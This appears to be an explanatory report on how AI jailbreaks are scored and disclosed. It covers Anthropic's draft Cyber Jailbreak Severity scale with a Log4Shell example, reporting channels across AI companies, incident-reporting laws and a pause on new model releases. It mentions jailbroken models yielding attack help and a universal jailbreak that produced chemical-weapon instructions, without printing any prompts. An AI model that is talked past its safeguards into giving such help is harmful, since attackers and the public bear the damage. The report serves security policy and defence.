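Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for doing this, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

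The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One technique works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It works on the first or second try |
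| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public |

The first and third axes measure different kinds of expertise. A jailbreak that is very useful to an expert hacker but takes great skill with language models to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

The four scores add up to a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, no matter how public or easy to use it is.

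Reviewers can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because a single output is very dangerous, because the provider has no quick fix, or because an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another one. The rule against lowering the level makes it harder for a company to downplay an embarrassing result after scoring the axes, though the company can still choose low scores.

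Adding the scores can also hide important differences. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as the first one does. A public jailbreak that is easy to use but adds little to existing tools might score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. A powerful, wide-ranging one that only a few specialists could find and use might also score 10, from 4 + 4 + 1 + 1. The second would become much more serious if somebody posted simple instructions online, so a score can go out of date within hours.

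#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with an example in which someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. The flaw became public in December 2021.

If this had happened in December 2021, and no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell, the capability gain would have been large because an attacker would have learned a previously unknown way into computers around the world. If the technique had worked only for that flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, but reviewers could still have raised the final level because the flaw was new, hard to find and in widely used software.

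Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The same jailbreak producing the same answer would now have a capability gain of zero and a level of CJS-0, because the answer no longer helps an attacker who has a scanner, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

The Amazon jailbreak would probably score very low for a similar reason, since weaker models matched everything Anthropic tested. A finding that took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks might rank as informational. That could mean the government overreacted, but Anthropic wrote the draft after the suspension and had an obvious interest in a scale that supported its position.

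#### When every model improves

The objection to this method is that the severity score can fall without anyone becoming safer. In the Log4Shell example, the lower score makes sense because defenders also know about the flaw and can repair it. Defenders don't gain the same protection when other models become more capable.

The scale measures how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, so it can miss a danger that many products share. Suppose five companies each sell a model that can break into a hospital's network, and each model has a jailbreak that unlocks this ability. If every company compares its own jailbreak with what attackers could get from the other four models, all five can report a capability gain of zero. Each company is right that fixing its own model alone would achieve little, but if all five fixed their models, attackers would lose the ability.

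A fixed scale, by contrast, would keep rating Log4Shell as critical for years after scanners could detect it, and staff would waste time on harmless reports. Anthropic's comparison is sensible for a team deciding which report to handle first, but much less suitable for a government that wants to know whether AI is making cyberattacks easier overall.

The drafters could reduce the problem by comparing a jailbreak only with what other models do without being jailbroken. Anthropic's defence in June would pass this test, because Anthropic said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass. In the hospital example, the other four jailbreaks would no longer count as existing tools, so each of the five companies would have to treat its own jailbreak as serious. An open-weight model that anyone could use for the attack should still count as an existing tool, because nobody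 can recall the copies.

The draft partly addresses the objection in another way. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack needs, so a model that does in an hour what others do in a week could still get a high score. Reviewers may also raise a level when they think the rubric underestimates the real risk. But the draft tells them to stop scoring when the capability gain is zero, and does not make clear whether they could still raise the level of a jailbreak rated CJS-0 for that reason.

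#### Later proposals

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. It grades a jailbreak's scope, capability gain and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. Ferreira, writing for Tom's Hardware, compares the forum's system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's draft as modelled on CVSS. Anthropic belongs to the forum, but that doesn't make the forum's proposal a new version of Anthropic's draft.

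Both remain proposals. A common scale would be most useful if two companies gave the same jailbreak the same score. The forum could test this with a set of old reports.

### Reporting a jailbreak to a company

A person who finds a serious jailbreak may have nowhere safe to send it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) compare what the leading companies offer people who report jailbreaks. Both have a stake because Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

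| Company and subject | How outsiders can report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Open programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; researchers coordinate publication with Anthropic |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounties, which pay for findings | Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement |
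| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Security bounty excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | No dedicated programme | Any vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

Having an email address for jailbreak reports doesn't ensure that an operator will reply to them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

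Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of attacks. Peng and colleagues' results support this view for individual techniques. Google's argument is stronger for the underlying weakness, which makes another technique possible after each fix, but that is hardly a reason to refuse reports of the current one.

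Confidentiality agreements are the most disputed part of the bounties. They keep dangerous prompts out of circulation while the company works on a fix. But Anthropic's agreement for its weapons bounty also covers jailbreaks that have already been fixed, unless Anthropic consents to disclosure. A researcher who finds that a reported prompt also works on a competitor's model may not be allowed to warn the competitor.

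Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months and then published it even if the company objected, which gave the company a reason to act before the deadline.

Some researchers post their jailbreaks on X instead. This gets attention quickly, but criminals can use the prompt until the company blocks it. The CJS scale could encourage publication, because it gives public techniques the maximum score for discoverability. A researcher whose report a company has ignored could raise the jailbreak's severity score by posting it. Others keep their findings to themselves or decline to join a bounty. Anthropic has warned that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel may be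 tempted to sell jailbreaks on the black market.

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid receiving written reports. If a user is later harmed, a report that the company received and ignored could help the victim prove negligence. It is therefore risky to leave the decision to accept reports entirely to the companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their severity rubrics, accept reports all year, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a deadline passes. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, warn every affected company at once and publish figures on how long fixes take. They model it on CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released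 FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process but can't make a company respond.

The largest companies already share some of this information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that its members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. This can help a company retrain its classifiers before an attack spreads from a competitor's model. The pharmacy isn't a member, so it benefits only if its provider passes on the protection.

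### Incidents that companies must report by law

The law mostly requires companies to report harm rather than jailbreaks. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that led to a blackout would have to be reported, but the Amazon researchers' jailbreak would not, because it harmed nobody.

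California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Harm from catastrophic misuse of a model counts as a critical safety incident, but a working jailbreak does not count merely because it could cause such harm. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

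These laws are aimed at companies that develop large models, so they would not apply to the pharmacy. Its main duty comes from HIPAA, which generally requires it to tell a customer whose prescriptions were exposed by a jailbreak within 60 days of discovering the breach. No comparable law requires it to report a jailbreak that involves only an unlisted discount.

Anthropic's promise to tell the government about significant jailbreaks therefore goes further than the incident laws. It could warn officials before anyone is hurt. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, much as companies decide the severity of the reports researchers send them.

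### Holding back new models

A provider can also delay a release until its safeguards are better. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

This reverses Anthropic's choice with Fable 5, which it released behind a broad filter to avoid a delay. Honest users have to wait for the new model's abilities, but Anthropic avoids having to repair a filter while attackers are probing it and customers depend on the product. The pause applies only to new models, so Anthropic still has to find and fix jailbreaks in released ones.
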